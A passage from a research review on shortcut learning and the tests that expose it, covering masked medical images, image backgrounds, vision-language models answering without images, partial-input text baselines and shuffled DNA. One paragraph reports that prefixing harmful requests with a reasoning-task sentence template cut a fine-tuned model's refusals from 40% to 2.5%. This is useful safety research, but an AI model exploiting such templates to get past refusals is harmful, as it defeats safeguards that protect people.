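The new models show whether the shortcut is enough to solve the dataset, while the existing model's scores are evidence about what it uses. These can differ greatly. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks on brain scans with four possible diagnoses. With the brain removed, simple classifiers trained on features from pretrained networks still got 84% to 88% of the scans right from the background, compared with 92% to 94% on full images. But when networks fine-tuned on the full scans were tested with the brain removed, their accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%, and guessing would give 25%. Removing the background instead lowered their accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

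The background alone is nearly enough to solve the task, but the fine-tuned networks perform almost as well without it. Their drop in performance when the brain is removed could be partly due to unfamiliar input, so the small drop when the background is removed is better evidence of what they rely on. The background images may also contain information about the brain if the hole follows its outline. A control showing only that outline would measure how much.

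The fine-tuned networks' internal features also predicted which of two collections a tumour scan came from with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger collection. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that finding this information in a network doesn't show that the network's decisions depend on it.

### Backgrounds in photographs

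In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) applied most of this procedure to image backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. To make background-only images, they covered the object's bounding box with repeated strips of the surrounding background. They avoided filling the hole with a generative model because it might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect.

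Networks trained only on backgrounds scored about 40% to 50%, both on other backgrounds and on the original photographs. Guessing would give 11%.

To find out whether ordinary networks use this information, they cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The new background came either from another image of the same class or from an image of a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference between the scores measures the effect of the background's class. These are the results for two ResNet-50 networks:

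| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Random backgrounds lowered the first network's accuracy by 20.7 points, of which pasting alone accounts for 6.4 and the mismatched background for 14.3. In the second network, pasting lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the mismatch did. Without the same-class control, the two networks would have seemed to rely on backgrounds about equally.

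These are averages over randomly chosen backgrounds, and some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a network trained on the nine classes answer with the background's class.

The reverse images need a neutral background, but no single choice is obviously neutral. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses plain black, plain white, and noise that has random phases but, like natural images, is stronger at low frequencies. If a network's score is similar on all three, the choice of background probably didn't cause it.

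### Medical images with the relevant part covered

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that networks could diagnose the disease from chest X-rays. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, removing most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. The results were similar to those on whole X-rays. The datasets therefore contained clues that had nothing to do with the lungs, though this doesn't show that a network trained on whole X-rays would use them.

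Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Mask of truth*. They trained networks to detect five conditions in 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained some networks on full images, some on images with the lungs covered, and some on images showing only the lungs. They made each masked version twice, once with a mask that followed the outline of the lungs and once with a rectangular mask, which hides their shape.

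They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs covered by a rectangle reached at least 0.74 on every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray did worse than the networks on every condition, with average AUCs from 0.60 to 0.77 depending on the condition.

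The results for the networks trained on full X-rays are more worrying. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. For some conditions, their AUC on the precisely outlined lungs was near or below 0.5.

Some of the evidence left after masking the lungs could be legitimate. An enlarged heart stays visible when the mask follows the outline of the lungs, and fluid around the lungs may show at their edges. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. With the lungs covered, he found 2 of 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart. He was the only reader, saw few images and wasn't told the direction of the X-ray, but the networks were evidently using information that he could not.

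The clues also seemed to be specific to the collection. On full X-rays from a different source, networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, while those trained on full images had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72. But the first group had not been trained on full X-rays, which may explain part of their poor performance.

The same method missed a problem in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the optic disc with the cup inside it. With the disc covered, networks did little better than guessing, as they should. But networks trained on the disc alone responded to the size of the visible area. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged this area in the images of only one class, the AUC rose to 1.0. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so relying on it is a shortcut, even though it comes from the region doctors examine. However, the mask's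 edge makes the size easy to measure, so a network trained on full photographs might not use it.

### Questions about X-rays without the X-ray

Vision-language models can take a different shortcut, answering from the text of the question and ignoring the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models from 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without their images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. The researchers also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On unseen questions, it outperformed every frontier model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

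The second result shows how much of that benchmark can be solved from the text. The retained accuracies are harder to interpret because they include lucky guesses. If a model scores 70% on balanced yes-or-no questions with the images and 50% by guessing without them, it keeps about 71% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that the models ignore images when they have them.

They also found that GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A test worded this way can therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

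Changing the image is a more direct test of use than removing it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question the same and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. In one version the new patient had the same answer to the question, and in the other the opposite answer. They then counted how many originally correct answers changed. Their measure is

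(changes with the opposite answer) − (changes with the same answer),

both as percentages. For Qwen3-VL-32B, this is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points, so its answers partly followed the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6% of its answers, a difference small enough to be chance. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so its difference was zero.

The same study shows why removing an image can mislead. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with noise, the three vision-language models that did use images said "no" every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present. On a benchmark where 80% of the correct answers are "no", such a model would score 80% on noise and appear to ignore images.

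A system whose answers follow the image may still rely on shortcuts within it, because the swapped X-rays differ in everything that goes with the diagnosis, including drains and other devices. Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region that radiologists had marked as the evidence. This changed between 6% and 34% of the correct answers from systems that used the image. On a smaller set of cases, it changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's, so the rest of the image often contained enough evidence for a correct answer.

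### Text with part of the input missing

Researchers call a model trained on only part of each example a partial-input baseline. For the pairs of premise and hypothesis described earlier, the usual baseline gets only the hypothesis. For multiple-choice tests, it gets the answers without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answers. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

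A high score doesn't always come from a trivial clue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined the reasoning of newer models and found that they sometimes worked out what the missing question probably was. If the choices are "Paris", "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Nice", a person might also guess that the question asks for the capital of France.

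Nor does a low score clear a dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by hiding the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence:

| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implies | Neutral | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Implies | Neutral |
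| E | Neutral | Contradicts | Implies |

Every code word occurs equally often with every label, so neither sentence's code alone gives any information about the label. As in the earlier four-bit example, only the combination does, and a model that sees both codes can use it to look up the label without reading the rest of either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar problem in SNLI, a real dataset of sentence pairs. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The gain equals 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun was "camera". The second model correctly chose "contradicts", apparently because people with cameras in the training sentences tended to be smiling.

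Models given the full input may still ignore such clues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this with SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, which usually means the hypothesis gives the answer away. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the girl's location in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

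A RoBERTa model trained on the full pairs got 73% of the edited SNLI examples right on average, compared with 91% of ordinary ones, so it was using the premise most of the time. But it scored only 42% when the edit changed "neutral" to "implies", which contradicts the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) reached a similar conclusion for multiple-choice tests. They tested 12 language models on 820 questions chosen to expose reliance on the answers alone, and the models showed no sign of relying on the answers alone when they also saw the question.

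Moving a single clue is an even more precise test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests language models that look for the mistake in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves the clue to another place in the record and leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the clue.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

A language model could also learn to associate a sentence structure with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a sentence's sequence of parts of speech its syntactic template. If questions with a certain template are always about countries, a model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because this nonsense question has the same template as "Where is Paris located?"

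They planted this shortcut in three OLMo-2 models by fine-tuning them on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, with each subject area tied to its own template. Then they tested the models with reworded prompts, using either the usual template for the subject or one from another subject. The table gives the accuracy of the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Change to the prompt | Usual template | Another subject's template |
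|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 75% | 63% |

Antonyms reversed the meaning of the prompt but hardly affected the answers, while using another subject's template nearly halved the accuracy. The models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters gave similar results. Random words preserved the whole sequence of parts of speech, but accuracy with them was only 22%, so the structure alone was not enough to produce the answers. The model probably also relied on some of the template's wording.

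Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on a sentiment task. With synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% on familiar templates to 36% on unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o was trained on that data. They classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with it, so any model whose mistakes depend on wording would tend to do better on the "familiar" templates, even if it had never learned the shortcut.

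The effect could matter for safety. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the requests began with a template from a reasoning task, which the model had apparently learned to associate with compliance. Some other templates increased refusals, including one from mathematics that raised the rate to 65% when placed after the request.

### Shuffled DNA

Genomics has a well-established surrogate for separating composition from order. DNA is a string of four bases, written A, C, G and T. Suppose a network is trained to recognise stretches of DNA that a certain protein binds. It should rely on the protein's motif, a short pattern such as TGACTCA. But if the bound stretches also contain more G and C than the unbound ones, the network could do well by counting those letters.

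One control is to shuffle the letters in each bound stretch and train the network to tell the real stretches from the shuffled ones. Shuffling preserves the count of each letter but changes how often particular letters appear next to each other. In most of the human genome, C followed by G is only about a fifth as common as chance would predict. A real stretch of 200 letters with 42 Cs and 42 Gs would have about two such pairs, and a shuffled one about nine. If these counts follow a Poisson distribution, a network could be right about 95% of the time without learning any motif, by calling every stretch with fewer than five such pairs real.

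In 1985, Stephen Altschul and Bruce Erickson published a way to shuffle a sequence that keeps the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. The sequence ACAGAT contains the pairs AC, CA, AG, GA and AT. We can treat each pair as an arrow from one letter to the next, so the sequence is a walk that uses every arrow once. Any other walk that starts at the same letter and uses every arrow once gives a sequence with the same pairs.

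1. For each letter except the one that ends the sequence, choose one of its arrows at random as the last exit.
2. Check that following the last exits from every letter leads to the final letter, and choose again if it doesn't. Here, the last exit from A must go to T, because a last exit to C would lead back to A and never reach T.
3. Shuffle each letter's other arrows.
4. Start at the first letter and follow the arrows in order, using each letter's last exit last.

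A shuffle of ACAGAT that keeps the same adjacent pairs can only swap the C and the G, so the possible results are ACAGAT itself and AGACAT. An ordinary shuffle has 120 possible results, and the other 118 change the pairs. Longer sequences have far more shuffles that keep the pairs, but a very short or repetitive one may have none except the original.

These shuffles also provide a neutral background for measuring the effect of a motif. A researcher makes N shuffled sequences, records the network's output f for each, overwrites a few letters with the motif and records the output again. The average effect is

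(1/N) Σ [f(x_i with motif) − f(x_i)].

Suppose the average output is 0.10 before the insertion and 0.62 after it, while inserting the motif's letters in a scrambled order gives 0.13. Then 0.49 of the 0.52 increase depends on the order of the letters, so the motif can change the output in random DNA. It might have less effect in real DNA, because other clues are present. Pair-preserving shuffles also change the counts of triplets and longer patterns, so a network can still learn to distinguish them from real DNA without recognising the motif.

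### How often the tests are right

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. A hit is a shortcut that the test finds, a miss is one it overlooks, and a false alarm is a shortcut it reports in a model that doesn't use it. A few of the experiments above provide such cases, sometimes as a side result:

| What the researchers knew | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
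| Random backgrounds in training (Xiao and colleagues) | Background only | False alarm: 15%, where chance is 11% |
| Black backgrounds in training (Xiao and colleagues) | Background only | False alarm: about 23% |
| Random backgrounds in training (Xiao and colleagues) | Same-class against random-class backgrounds | Correctly found almost no effect |
| Label split between two sentences (Feng and colleagues) | One sentence at a time | Miss |
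| Templates tied to subjects (Shaib and colleagues) | Template from another subject | Hit in all three models |

Networks that had never seen an informative background still beat chance, probably because the size of the covered box reveals the size of the object. The five networks trained on all of ImageNet scored between 12% and 21% on backgrounds alone, but this leakage could explain scores that high. The evidence that they use backgrounds comes from the swaps, which lowered their accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

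One system in the X-ray experiment receives only the image. Swapping in an X-ray with the opposite answer changed 59.5% of its correct answers, but covering the marked region changed only 6.3%. A researcher who used only the second test might have concluded that the system hardly uses the image.

These are single cases, so they can't establish error rates. Estimating those would require testing many models with a planted shortcut and many without one. If a test flagged 40 of 50 models with the shortcut and 5 of 50 without it, its hit rate would be 80% and its false-alarm rate 10%. Even then, if only one model in ten used the shortcut in practice, more than half of the flagged models would not be using it. There appear to be no published hit and false-alarm rates for Gaussian clones, texture-only images, n-gram text or pair-preserving DNA shuffles.

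Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's output, so nobody has to name the shortcut first. Sourget and colleagues made them with SHAP, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes. In X-rays that the network classified as showing an enlarged heart, SHAP highlighted pacemakers, a shortcut that a doctor would understand at once. With the lungs covered, it highlighted the image's edges for no apparent reason. In the retina photographs it highlighted the optic disc. This looks reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the disc's size or its structure. Testing the network with a surrogate that changes only the size can show which it uses.

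Another approach compares unaltered examples with and without the shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier network for detecting pneumothorax that had an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports a larger gap on Waterbirds, a set of images in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. A standard network was 88.8% accurate on ordinary test images but 32.2% accurate on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

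Group comparisons avoid the problem of unfamiliar edits, but someone has to label the shortcut in every test image, and the groups may differ in other ways. For example, patients without chest drains might have smaller lung collapses that are harder to see. A surrogate can avoid this difference by changing the drain without changing the lungs.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Nearly all these tests begin with a person choosing what to keep and what to destroy. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use, since a complete list would amount to a set of rules for solving the task. People are also unlikely to list clues they can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which experts can't see any sign of it.

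Covering the lungs partly avoids this problem because the researcher has to name only the intended signal. If a model still succeeds, it must be using something else, even if nobody knows what. But this kind of test works only when the intended signal is confined to a known place and the shortcut is outside it. The test missed the size of the optic disc, and it could miss a faint pattern of noise that one hospital's scanner adds to the whole image, including the lungs.
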